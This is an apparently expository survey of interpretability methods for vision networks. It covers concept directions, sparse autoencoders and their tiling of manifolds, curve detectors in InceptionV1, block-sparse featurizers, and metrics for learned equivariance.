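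The writing direction comes from the same covariance formula, with the detector's reading ⟨w, φ⟩ in place of the label. The calculation uses only patches for which the detector is on, because many concepts exclude one another. A patch that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree, so the two are negatively correlated across all patches, which skews the estimate. Doumanoglou and colleagues assume that this correlation disappears among patches that contain the concept. They also push each reading direction toward a right angle with the writing directions of all other concepts, as in the example with s and t.

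The last part of the method connects the directions to the network's later layers. If a patch lies exactly on every detector's threshold, the detectors provide no clear evidence for any concept, so the network's classification should be uncertain too. During training, the method moves an image's patches to such a point and rewards directions for which the network's prediction is then close to uniform across classes. This assumes that the network would not predict any class over the others when evidence is missing.

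The method found all three pairs of directions in artificial data with three known concepts in eight dimensions. Doumanoglou and colleagues then applied it to the last convolutional layer of five image and video classifiers and labelled the detectors with Network Dissection. A detector's precision is the share of its activating patches that contain the concept in its label. The table compares single units with an equal number of learned directions.

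| Network | Precision, units | Precision, directions | Patches with a detector on, units | Patches with a detector on, directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 63% | 86% |
| ResNet50 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 50% | 86% |
| EfficientNet | 0.56 | 0.74 | 51% | 85% |
| ResNet18 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 49% | 86% |
| VGG16 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 58% | 85% |

The advantage in precision is large except in VGG16. This fits the earlier human experiments, in which VGG16's learned directions were spread over fewer units than ResNet-50's.

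The detectors are precise but miss most examples of their concepts. In ResNet18, they found 20% of the relevant patches on average, compared with 60% for classifiers trained on labels. Combining all detectors with the same label raised the detectors' share to 35%, so the method often splits what people would call one concept across several directions.

Doumanoglou and colleagues checked that the two directions in a pair belong together by altering images to increase a detector's reading and recording which way the activations moved. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, the cosine between this movement and the writing direction was above 0.7 for about 90% of pairs. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. That is far closer than chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but the activations could also have moved in other directions.

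They also changed activations directly in ResNet18, which had classified one photograph as a driveway with 69% confidence. When they replaced the activity for "building" with that for "airplane", the prediction became "runway", with 57% confidence. One example is weak evidence, but a correct writing direction should produce this kind of change.

### What a sparse autoencoder learns

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are now the most common way to find directions without labels. In the basic version, an encoder turns an activation vector φ into a list of feature activations f, and a decoder rebuilds φ from them:

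f = ReLU(W(φ − c) + b)

φ̂ = Df + c

Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

‖φ − φ̂‖² + λ Σ fₖ.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards small feature activations, which leaves most of them at zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Another version, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. There are usually many more features than units.

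Each feature therefore has two directions, row k of W for reading it and column k of D for writing it. When researchers compare the directions in an SAE's dictionary, they normally mean the columns of D. The objective favours any set of directions that can rebuild the activations with few active features, whether or not those directions match concepts that people would recognise.

The ReLU prevents feature activations from being negative, so one feature can't naturally represent both ends of an axis. Suppose the activations are φ = xd, where d has length one and x varies evenly from −1 to 1. A feature that writes along d can represent only positive values of x, so a second feature that writes along −d has to represent the negative values.

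A single feature with activation x + 1 could cover the whole axis if the constant c were moved to one end. This feature would be active for almost every input, with an average activation of 1, whereas the activations of the two separate features add up to 0.5 on average. The penalty is therefore lower when the axis is split.

In the toy layer, an SAE would tend to represent viewpoint with two features, one for heads turned right, along (0.8, −0.6), and one for heads turned left, along (−0.8, 0.6). A frontal head would activate neither. An investigator who labels the features one by one runs into the same problem as with a pair of rectified units. To recover the axis, the investigator has to find two features that have opposite directions and are never active together, then subtract one from the other.

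### Opposed features in DINOv2

Such pairs do occur in a large vision transformer. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 features on the final layer of the self-supervised network DINOv2. DINOv2 represents each image with 256 patch tokens and five tokens that belong to no particular patch, and each token is a vector of 768 activations. The SAE could use about eight features per token and explained more than 88% of the variance.

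A small number of the features formed pairs with nearly opposite directions, such as left and right, white and black shirts, and vertical and horizontal lines. Fel and colleagues warn that a search for similar features would treat the members of such a pair as unrelated. The features were also spread over many units. On a scale from 0, for an equal mixture of all units, to 1, for a single unit, they scored only slightly above random directions, which score about 0.2.

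Some features would be hard to label from the regions where they are active. One of the most important features for recognising a rabbit was active almost everywhere except on the rabbit. It looked like a background detector, but its activity disappeared when the researchers removed the rabbit from the image. They call such features "Elsewhere" concepts.

The SAE assumes that each token contains only a few concepts, but three features were active throughout the data set, encoding whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Fel and colleagues fitted linear decoders for a patch's position in every layer. In early layers, the decoding directions spanned many dimensions, and the decoders could identify the exact position. By the final layers, the directions had collapsed to a plane, and the decoders could no longer recover exact positions. Fel and colleagues compare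 this to replacing cells that each respond to one place with axis coding, where one axis represents horizontal position and another vertical. This is good evidence that a trained network can store a spatial variable along straight directions, although the variable is the position of a patch in the picture rather than the position or angle of an object.

The dictionary as a whole also looked less like a set of independent directions than the usual theory predicts. Many features pointed in similar directions, more than in a random dictionary, and they were concentrated in part of the space. Fel and colleagues propose a different geometry, in which each token is a sum of mixtures:

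φ = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ, where αᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ αᵢⱼ = 1 for each i.

Each index i labels a group of landmarks aᵢⱼ, such as kinds of animal, colours or textures, and only a few groups contribute to any one token. A token for a brown rabbit lies near "rabbit" in the animal group and near "brown" in the colour group. Transformers can easily produce such sums because each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads.

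In this geometry, concepts are points or regions. An axis is the special case of a group with two landmarks, which form the ends of a line segment. Pushing activations along a direction would strengthen a concept only until they reached the landmark. Pushing them further would take them outside the range the network normally produces. An earlier survey, *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), similarly notes that one direction can correspond to unrelated concepts depending on the size of the activation vector.

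The evidence for this proposal is preliminary, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge. They found that a straight line between two tokens quickly leaves the region where real tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to it. But a path made of real tokens would stay close to the data under almost any geometry. They also rebuilt the tokens of an image from mixtures of ten landmarks about as accurately as the SAE did. This comparison favours the mixtures, because the landmarks came from each image separately, while the SAE's features had to work for all images.

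Even if the proposal is right, the activations alone may not reveal the groups. A regular hexagon, for example, is both the sum of three line segments and the sum of two triangles. An investigator who saw only the hexagon could not tell whether it came from three two-ended axes or from two sets of three categories. Fel and colleagues suggest using information from earlier layers and from the attention weights.

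### Whether vision SAEs are interpretable

Researchers often judge SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations and how few features they use. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether good scores on these measures indicate that people can understand the features. They trained 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three SAE designs, three vision networks (DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer) and three image collections. Each SAE had 12,288 features.

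Chiaburu and colleagues' main measure adapts an automated score from research on language models. They divide each image into a grid of 16 squares, and a captioning model describes each square. A language model then receives the captions for five of a feature's top images, along with the feature's activation in each square, and writes an explanation of the feature. The language model next predicts the activations for five other top images and five random ones, using only this explanation and the captions for those images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The score fell to about zero when they shuffled the captions.

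To compare the score with human judgment, the researchers recruited 21 people to do the same task with pictures instead of captions, and 16 gave usable answers. The study covered only two features, one for branches and one for water, because even these took 25 minutes on average. Across the 14 images in which the feature was active, human and language model scores correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The language model scored higher than the average person on both features. This supports the method for features with simple names but provides little evidence about features that are harder to describe.

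Averaging their results over the three networks and three image collections gives the following comparison:

| | Basic SAE | TopK | Matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of features active | 50% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Variance explained | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| Highest similarity between two features | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monosemanticity score | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.006 |
| Automated score | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

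Matching pursuit picks features one at a time, choosing whichever best fits the part of the activation not yet explained. All three designs reconstruct the activations about equally well, but their automated scores differ greatly. Matching pursuit ranks first on the automated score but last on the monosemanticity score, which measures whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another.

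Across the 27 SAEs, neither of these two scores correlated strongly with the other or with any standard measure. Some standard measures correlated strongly with each other, but not always as expected. Under the usual hypothesis, concepts are both sparse and nearly at right angles, but the SAEs with the sparsest features tended to have the features most similar to each other. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure can establish that an SAE is interpretable.

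Part of the disagreement comes from the formulas. The monosemanticity score multiplies the similarity of each pair of images by the feature's activations for both, then averages over all pairs, including those where the feature is inactive. A feature that is fully active for 1% of images, all identical, would score only 0.0001, while a feature with an activation of 0.5 for every image would score 0.05 with an average image similarity of just 0.2. Features that are active often therefore tend to score higher, which is enough to put matching pursuit at a disadvantage.

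The similarity measure reports the largest absolute similarity among about 75 million pairs of features, so it counts two opposite directions as duplicates. An SAE that represented viewpoint perfectly, with one feature for each end of the axis, would get the worst possible result.

The automated score is also limited, because a low value can result from a poor caption rather than an obscure feature. The captioning model was instructed to describe only textures, shapes and colours, so it would probably miss a feature for the angle of a head. The two interpretability scores can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether an SAE helps. For DINOv2 on bird photographs, the network's own units had a higher monosemanticity score than the SAE's features (0.060 against 0.050) but a lower automated score (0.28 against 0.35).

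### Evidence that a direction belongs to the network

A direction can look convincing because of the pictures, the labels or the fitting method, even if the network doesn't use it. The most relevant check for a concept that involves a transformation is to apply the transformation to new inputs. A proposed viewpoint axis should predict how the network's activations change when people who weren't in the fit turn their heads, including at angles that were also left out. A proposed identity axis should give nearly the same reading for each of these people throughout the turn, while still distinguishing them from one another.

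Passing this test shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it. To show that they do, an investigator has to change the activations along the writing direction and compare the result with the effect of changing the image itself. The change should stay within the range that real images produce, and random directions should serve as a control.

A large effect on the output isn't enough to identify a concept direction either. Doumanoglou and colleagues found that principal components influenced the predictions of four of the five networks at least as much as any other set of directions. Yet the detectors built from them were the least precise, at 0.29 or below. A direction that mixes many concepts can affect many classes at once, so the effect must be the specific one expected from the concept.

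Another check is stability, meaning whether a method finds the same directions when it is run again. Fel and colleagues note that ordinary SAEs find different features when retrained on the same network, so some of those features must depend on chance in training. To reduce this, they required every feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations. But a method can also be stable because its rules leave little room for variation. Principal component analysis gives the same answer every time, whether or not its components correspond to concepts. Failing this check therefore counts against a direction more than passing it counts in its favour.

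Retraining the network itself is a harder test. The units of two networks have no common order, so the test has to compare readings instead of weights. If both networks have an axis for viewpoint, their readings should rise and fall together over the same set of images. Some concepts, such as a full turn, take up a plane, and any two directions at right angles within that plane describe it equally well. Individual directions may therefore differ between runs even when the plane is the same, so the comparison has to be between planes.

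## Rotations and other loops: the case of curve detectors

The best-studied concept of this circular kind is the orientation of a curve in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 trained on ImageNet. A straight line looks the same after a turn of 180°, but an arc that bulged upwards then bulges downwards, and it looks the same only after 360°. A curve's orientation therefore runs through 360° and needs at least two directions. Researchers have described InceptionV1's representation of it in terms of units, SAE features and blocks of directions, so the three can be compared on one concept.

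### Ten rotated copies of one unit

In mixed3b, an early layer of the network, ten units respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give seven arguments that these units are curve detectors. First, the photographs that activate them most show curves at the expected orientation. Second, feature visualization produces curves every time. Third, drawn curves activate a unit only near its preferred orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly. Fourth, as a photograph that activates one detector is gradually rotated, that detector's activation fades and the detector for the next orientation becomes active. The other three arguments concern the connections between units.

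A label such as "curve bulging to the upper left" would be correct for one of these units, but it would not mention rotation. The transformation becomes visible only when we compare the units' tuning curves, which plot activation against orientation. Rotating the image by 36° moves each activation approximately to the next unit. This is why Olah and colleagues used curve detectors as an example in their article on equivariance.

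An investigator with all ten tuning curves can also read the orientation of a new curve from the units' activations. Suppose each tuning curve is a Gaussian bump with a standard deviation of 20° and the preferred orientations are 36° apart. A curve at 10° then activates the unit that prefers 0° at 0.88 and the unit that prefers 36° at 0.43. Their ratio, 2.05, identifies the orientation, and it stays the same if a fainter curve reduces both activations in proportion. Unit-level work therefore recovered this concept very well. Investigators could name the concept, read its value and predict the effect of a rotation because they treated the units as a family instead of labeling each one separately.

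### Weights that rotate with the units

The connections between units have the same symmetry. The detectors in mixed3b get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Olah and colleagues show in *Zoom In* that the weights from an early detector to a later one with the same orientation are positive along the shape of a curve, so matching pieces of curve at those points excite the later unit. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it at the same points. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the later detector.

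Rotated weights can also remove the dependence on orientation. Let aₖ(p) be the activation of detector k at position p, and let Wₖ(p) be the weight from there to a later unit, whose input is

u = Σₖ Σₚ Wₖ(p) aₖ(p).

Rotating the image by one step, R, moves the activation of detector k at p to detector k + 1 at Rp. If the weights satisfy Wₖ₊₁(Rp) = Wₖ(p), the rotation only reorders the terms of the sum, so u stays the same. InceptionV1 builds circle detectors from curve detectors in this way and repeats the pattern at several sizes. The symmetry can't be exact, because a 36° rotation does not map a square grid of pixels onto itself.

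Similarly, *Zoom In* describes how separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other over several layers before later units combine them.

Two experiments support this account of curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, following the algorithm they had found in InceptionV1. The artificial detectors responded much like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is stronger evidence than a close fit to the activations, because a wrong account of the weights would probably not have produced working detectors. Olah and colleagues trained a network in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images badly because they had not tuned it, but it learned counterparts of many of InceptionV1's rotated families, including curve detectors.

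The main drawback of the approach is that it is laborious. Researchers have to look through many units by hand to find a family, and some families have "holes" where a rotated copy is missing. The approach also requires units that line up with the concept. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) divides reverse engineering into understanding all the units and then understanding the weights between them, and the second step depends on the first. In Parde and colleagues' face network, viewpoint was spread thinly over all 512 units, so there would be no family to start from.

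### Features between the known detectors

Even in mixed3b, the ten units leave gaps between some orientations. The layer also has "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two very different orientations and cover part of the missing range. As with other mixed units, a double-curve unit alone cannot distinguish its two orientations, but subtracting a unit that responds to only one of them leaves a detector for the other.

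In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for such combinations. InceptionV1 splits the layer into branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton studied the branch with 5×5 filters, where the curve detectors are concentrated. The SAE had eight times as many features as the branch has units. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to drawn curves at orientations that no unit covered.

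The SAE mainly split one double-curve unit into three features, two for single curves and one that still responded to both. When Gorton retrained the SAE with a stronger penalty on feature activations, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features strengthened. This supports Gorton's suspicion that the leftover double-curve feature was a failure of the SAE. It also means the list of features depends partly on a setting the investigator chooses.

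A layer can represent orientations that fall between those of its units. With the tuning curves assumed above, a curve midway between two detectors is 18° from each and activates both at 0.67. Adding a feature for that orientation makes the orientation easier to see but adds no information. New features matter more where the gap between units is wide or where the only unit covering it is mixed.

Gorton calls the work a very early report and relies on selected examples. Gorton adds in an appendix that many features in mixed3b spread across several branches, so an SAE trained on one branch misses part of them. Curve features are among the least affected, but no feature lies entirely within the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated one has about 80% of its positive weights there.

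Vision transformers also seem to represent the orientation of curves. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports SAE features in a transformer's second layer that each respond to curves at a particular angle and together cover all angles. Unlike in InceptionV1, where individual units have this tuning, the evidence here comes from an SAE, which can produce narrowly tuned features even when the activations form a smooth loop.

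### Why an autoencoder cuts a loop into arcs

Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1 around zero, and an SAE may use only one feature for each point. It minimizes the error by dividing the circle into equal arcs and pointing each feature at the middle of one. A point δ degrees from the middle of its arc then has a squared error of sin²δ. The average error is 18% of the variance with four features, 5% with eight and 0.6% with 24. Adding features keeps improving the reconstruction, even though the circle represents just one concept.

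Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on such a circle with the usual sparsity penalty. The loss kept falling as dozens of features each covered a smaller arc. They worry that common concepts of this kind could take up most of a large SAE's features. In a simulation with one such manifold and many simple concepts, an SAE with 100 million features learned only 3 million concepts.

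However, when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs soon stopped benefiting from extra features and did not tile the manifold. Curves may be closer to this case, because a faint curve activates the detectors less than a sharp one. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether SAEs trained on real networks behave this way. The extra curve features that Gorton found could come from the SAE tiling the manifold, from the mixing in double-curve units, or from both.

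### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways an SAE can represent a concept manifold. It captures the manifold if a small, fixed group of features, no more than the manifold has dimensions, reconstructs every point on it. For a circle in a plane, that would be two features that act as coordinates. Bhalla and colleagues divide tiling into two cases: shattering, when the features barely overlap, and dilution, when many redundant features overlap and no compact group is enough.

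They also prove a condition for capture. The SAE must reconstruct the manifold accurately, its dictionary must contain k features whose directions span the k dimensions that the manifold occupies, and no two features anywhere in the dictionary may be too similar. The cosine between their directions has to be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.33 for a circle in a plane but only 0.09 for a loop that bends through six dimensions. The TopK SAEs that Chiaburu and colleagues trained on vision networks broke this rule by a wide margin.

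The theorem also applies to ideally chosen feature activations, which a trained encoder may not produce. ReLU also keeps activations from being negative, so two features can reach only the wedge between their directions and can't cover a circle around zero.

To see which outcome occurs in practice, Bhalla and colleagues first built artificial data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features and varied how many could be active at once. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active features. They shattered the manifolds with fewer and diluted them with more.

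Their evidence from natural data comes from a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and concerns concepts such as years, days of the week and colours. They tested five SAE designs and found that reconstructing a manifold took many more features than the manifold had dimensions. Among the features for years, some responded to the final digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. The SAEs' behaviour was therefore closest to dilution. These results do not establish that SAEs dilute visual concepts, and Gorton's curve features look like tiling.

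If an SAE tiles a manifold, an investigator has to find the features that belong together. Comparing their directions is unreliable, because features for distant parts of a loop can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead use an Ising model, from physics, to estimate how strongly two features promote or exclude each other after accounting for how often each is active and for the influence of the others. The couplings are positive between features that capture a manifold, which are active together, and strongly negative between features that shatter one, since only one of them is active at a time. In a small test with three features for each of three concepts, the couplings separated the concepts clearly, but the similarity of directions did not.

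### Blocks of directions

A more direct remedy is to build the groups into the autoencoder. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues model each activation vector as a sum of a few points, each from a different manifold that occupies only a few dimensions. Their block-sparse featurizer (BSF) replaces the single directions of an SAE with blocks of b directions:

φ̂ = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + D_G z_G

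Here D_g contains the b directions of block g, z_g contains the input's b coordinates within that block, and G is the number of blocks. Two of the three versions keep the k blocks with the largest norm,

‖z_g‖ = √(z_g1² + … + z_gb²),

and set the others to zero. The remaining version shrinks every block's norm and removes the blocks that reach zero.

The norm indicates whether the concept is present, and the coordinates indicate which value it has. For a round loop, rotating a curve would change the coordinates but not the norm, so the same block has an invariant norm and equivariant coordinates. Without a ReLU, the coordinates can be negative, which lets them follow the whole loop.

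The norm is also the same for any choice of perpendicular axes within the block, so no direction in it is special. Fel and colleagues interpret a block by applying principal component analysis to its contributions instead of using its learned coordinates.

The method was tested on artificial sums of known manifolds. Each manifold was matched with the block whose activity best predicted its presence, and the score measured how much of the manifold's variance that block reconstructed. The three versions of the BSF scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the maximum of 0.99, while an ordinary SAE scored about 0.53.

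An SAE is the special case of a BSF in which each block has one direction, and one direction can reconstruct at most half the variance of a circle, so the low score doesn't mean that the SAE lost the information. The test confirms that BSFs can separate manifolds that are added together, which is harder than finding one manifold on its own. But the data followed exactly the model that BSFs assume, so the test provides little evidence about whether real activations follow it.

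### One block for the whole loop

Curve detectors allow a test on a real network where much of the answer is already known. Fel and colleagues trained a BSF with 16-dimensional blocks on InceptionV1, then showed the network drawn curves at every orientation. A single block was active at all orientations, whereas each unit or SAE feature was active over only a limited range.

They then split the block's contribution into harmonics. If m(θ) is the contribution for a curve at orientation θ,

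m(θ) = m₀ + Σₙ (pₙ cos nθ + qₙ sin nθ),

where m₀ is the average contribution and each pₙ and qₙ is a vector. The first harmonic (n = 1) goes once around a loop as the curve makes a full turn. The second goes round twice, so it returns to the same point every 180°, and the third does so every 120°.

The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Any repeating signal can be written as a sum of harmonics, so Fel and colleagues checked whether noise could have produced the higher ones. They kept the first harmonic of the block's input and replaced the rest with equally strong noise. The second and third harmonics then each accounted for only 0.04% of the variance.

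This rules out noise, but ordinary tuning curves also produce higher harmonics. If every unit has the same Gaussian tuning curve with width σ in radians, the share of harmonic n is proportional to exp(−n²σ²), whatever the units' preferred orientations are. The last column of the table gives the result for the 20° width assumed earlier.

| Harmonic | Block's contribution | Raw curve response | Units with Gaussian tuning of 20° |
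|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.9% | 43.6% | 43.4% |
| 2 | 18.3% | 25.9% | 30.1% |
| 3 | 12.0% | 16.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 7.4% | 7.0% |

The model agrees closely with the raw response, considering that it has only one adjustable number. The width is also realistic, since it predicts that a curve 45° from the preferred orientation barely activates a detector, as in mixed3b. A bump narrower than a cosine is a sum of harmonics, so the higher harmonics need not be a separate code that the study of units had missed. The block's own loop is somewhat rounder than the raw response, with more of its variance in the first harmonic.

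Fel and colleagues use the second harmonic to explain why some curve detectors repeat every 180°, and cite Olah and colleagues for the observation. Olah and colleagues, however, report this repetition for some rotated families in general and explain it by symmetry. A line, for example, looks the same after half a turn. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b cover the full 360° without repeating, although curve detectors in the two preceding layers respond weakly to the opposite orientation.

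The second harmonic helps explain how a later unit could lose the distinction between opposite curves. If f(θ) is the tuning curve of one detector, adding the detector for the opposite orientation gives f(θ) + f(θ + 180°). The odd harmonics cancel and the even ones remain, so the sum repeats every 180°. Adding two opposite detectors is nearly equivalent to reading the second harmonic here, because little of the variance lies in the fourth harmonic and above.

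### Lighting and shadow in DINOv3

No one has mapped a family of units for most concepts. Fel and colleagues therefore also trained BSFs on the final layer of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. To decide how large the blocks should be, they first estimated how many bits it would take to transmit an activation vector with a fixed accuracy. They couldn't choose the size by reconstruction quality, because it always improves with larger blocks.

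Blocks save bits because one index identifies several directions. Specifying which 8 of 4,096 blocks are active takes about 81 bits. If each block has three directions, specifying the same 24 directions separately out of 12,288 takes about 247 bits. Larger blocks also require more coordinates, which limits the saving. In the version with perpendicular directions inside each block, descriptions were shortest with two to four directions per block. Even blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average, so a typical concept in this layer seems to span more than one dimension, but not many more.

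To look for a concept with known values, they rendered 12 three-dimensional objects, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving the sun around and above them. They ranked the blocks by how closely each block's contribution followed the lighting across all the objects. One block followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object, another followed the amount of shadow, and both were active for every object. The norm of the sunlight block rose and fell with the true brightness at every height of the sun.

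This is good evidence that the network separates lighting from the identity of the object. It is weaker than a test on new objects, because the same models were used to select and check the blocks. The sunlight block also differs from the curve block in what can be read from it. The norm can indicate how brightly an object is lit without indicating where the light comes from, because the sun's direction runs through a full circle and different points on that circle can give the same brightness.

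### Whether the loop replaces the units

For curves, the block and the family of units largely describe the same activations, but the block is more complete because it can include the double-curve units and others that contribute a little. It also groups these units automatically, while the family took months to understand.

After finding the block, Fel and colleagues still had to test the network on curves of known orientation to learn what the block's coordinates meant, as the earlier researchers had done with units. An investigator who did not already suspect that orientation mattered would have to interpret a 16-dimensional cloud of points.

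The loop also doesn't show how the network produces it. Each detector switches on at its own threshold, and describing the loop in rotated coordinates would hide these thresholds. The rotated weights show how simpler detectors build the curve family and how later units turn it into circle detectors, and the hand-built network confirms much of this explanation. The block describes what the layer represents at one stage of this process, so it completes the unit-level account of curves but does not replace it.

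The evidence that networks use such blocks comes from a different network, the image generator SDXL. Fel and colleagues trained a BSF on it and found a block for pretzels. When they set the block to different points on its manifold during image generation, SDXL produced different pretzels. They did similar experiments with hats, men and coffee, and neighbouring points gave similar images. Regions within a block had a clear meaning, unlike arbitrary directions.

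A comparable experiment on curves would move InceptionV1's activations part of the way round the loop and check whether later units respond as if the picture had been rotated. Circle detectors should hardly change, while units that depend on a curve's orientation should change predictably. If both predictions held, the network would be using the loop as a whole. If the shift worked only on some stretches of the loop, the separate detectors would better describe what later layers use.

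## Measuring how a transformation acts on activations

To move activations part of the way round a loop, an investigator has to know where they should end up. One way to find out is to transform many images by a known amount, record the activations before and after, and fit an operator that maps the first set to the second. The operator should predict the activations for objects that were not used in the fit, and applying it twice should predict the effect of transforming an image twice.

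### Fitting a linear map

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, looked for a matrix A and a vector b for each transformation g such that

φ(gx) ≈ Aφ(x) + b

for every image x. For one step to the right in the toy layer, A is the identity matrix and b is (4, −3). For real layers, they minimised

λR(A) + (1/n) Σ ℓ(φ(gxᵢ), Aφ(xᵢ) + b),

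where ℓ measures the prediction error, R penalises complicated matrices and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty the fit is poor, because a layer with d activations needs d² weights. The best results came from letting each predicted activation depend on only a few others near the matching position in the image.

If a layer keeps all the information in an image, some map from the original image's activations to the transformed image's activations must exist, since one could recover the image, transform it and run it through the layers again. The informative finding is therefore that one simple map works for every image.

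Lenc and Vedaldi tested how transformations act on activations in AlexNet, which misclassified 43% of ImageNet photographs. Flipping the photographs upside down or rotating them by 90° raised the error to 75%. They then inserted a fitted map after one of the convolutional layers to undo the effect of the flip or rotation on the activations.

| Layer with the map | Error, upside-down flip | Error, 90° rotation |
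|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| First | 43% | 44% |
| Third | 46% | 47% |
| Fifth | 51% | 53% |

The maps recovered most of the lost accuracy, though less of it in later layers. This doesn't prove that they reproduced the transformation, because they were trained to reduce classification errors and could produce any activations that later layers classify correctly. Maps fitted to match the true activations came closer to them, but led to more classification errors from the third layer onward.

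The maps also show how the transformation relates to individual units. Lenc and Vedaldi counted a channel as approximately invariant if a copy of that channel, with its activations moved to their new positions, could replace the mixture of channels in the map. In the fifth layer, 99.6% of channels met this criterion for a left–right flip, but only 18% did for an upside-down flip. Someone studying single channels could therefore describe the effect of the left–right flip but would miss much of the effect of the upside-down flip.

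### Measuring very small changes

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure what happens as the amount of transformation approaches zero. Let g_t be the transformation by amount t, and ρ(g_t) the change it should cause in the output of a function f. The Lie derivative is

Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ(g_t)⁻¹ f(g_t x)] at t = 0.

The expression in brackets transforms the input, then undoes the expected change in the output. If f is equivariant, nothing is left over and the derivative is zero. Averaging ‖Lf(x)‖² over images and dividing by the number of outputs gives a single error score. The chain rule also splits the derivative for a whole network F into one contribution per layer,

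LF = Σᵢ Jᵢ Lfᵢ,

where Jᵢ is the derivative of all the layers after layer i.

Across 410 image classifiers, more accurate networks had smaller equivariance errors. At the same accuracy, transformers were about as equivariant under shifts as convolutional networks, even though convolution is designed to be shift-equivariant. Much of the error came from aliasing. When a layer lowers the resolution or applies a nonlinear function, fine detail can turn into false coarse detail, which then moves by the wrong amount when the image shifts. The networks were also less equivariant on images unlike their training data, such as medical scans.

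The main weakness of the Lie derivative is that the investigator has to assume ρ. If we assume that the toy layer's output should stay the same, the derivative is (4, −3) per step, which looks like a violation although the layer is perfectly equivariant. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) demonstrated the problem with four networks that processed sets of points. The network built to be exactly equivariant under rotation had the worst error score, 1.00, and an untrained network had the best, 0.25. The untrained network's output barely depended on its input, so rotating the input barely changed the output.

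Schlesinger and colleagues instead compare the relationships between images. Let K be a table of the similarities between the activation vectors of every pair of images, and K′ the same table after the transformation, both centred to remove averages. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is

CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖).

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) equals 1 if the transformation rotates, reflects or shifts the activation space as a whole, and the investigator doesn't have to specify how. The equivariant network had the highest CKA and the untrained one had the lowest. But CKA doesn't provide an operator, and it can be low for an equivariant layer whose activations change in a more complicated way. For example, one exactly equivariant code that included squared activations scored about 0.74, and linear maps fitted to it also had large errors.

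*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) scores equivariance and invariance separately. In ResNet-18, equivariance fell with depth while invariance rose. Training on shifted, rotated and rescaled images raised both scores in the deep layers, equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41, so a layer can gain one without losing the other. However, Schlesinger and colleagues found that this method counts activity that moves between channels as lost information. Rotating a curve moves activity from one curve detector to the next, so the method could miss that kind of equivariance.

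### When no operator can exist

An exact operator requires that scenes with the same activations still match after the transformation. Sun tested a version of this condition on the outputs of four networks. Sun took pairs of images with nearly the same output, using a threshold that only 1% of random pairs would meet, and changed the hue of both images. Between 25% and 46% of the pairs still matched, which is far above chance but low enough that an operator for hue can be only approximate.

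For a linear layer, the size of the problem can be calculated. Suppose a layer keeps u and discards v, and the transformation changes u to 2u + v. The activation moves by u + v, but no operator on u can predict v. If u and v are independent and vary equally, the best operator's typical error is 1/√2, or 71%, of the error from leaving the activation alone. More generally, the ratio is

κ/√(1 + κ²),

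where κ is the size of the unpredictable part of the movement relative to the predictable part. Discarding information does no harm unless the transformation brings it back, as when a turning head reveals an ear that the front view hid. The formula was accurate for controlled linear networks but a poor predictor for real ones.

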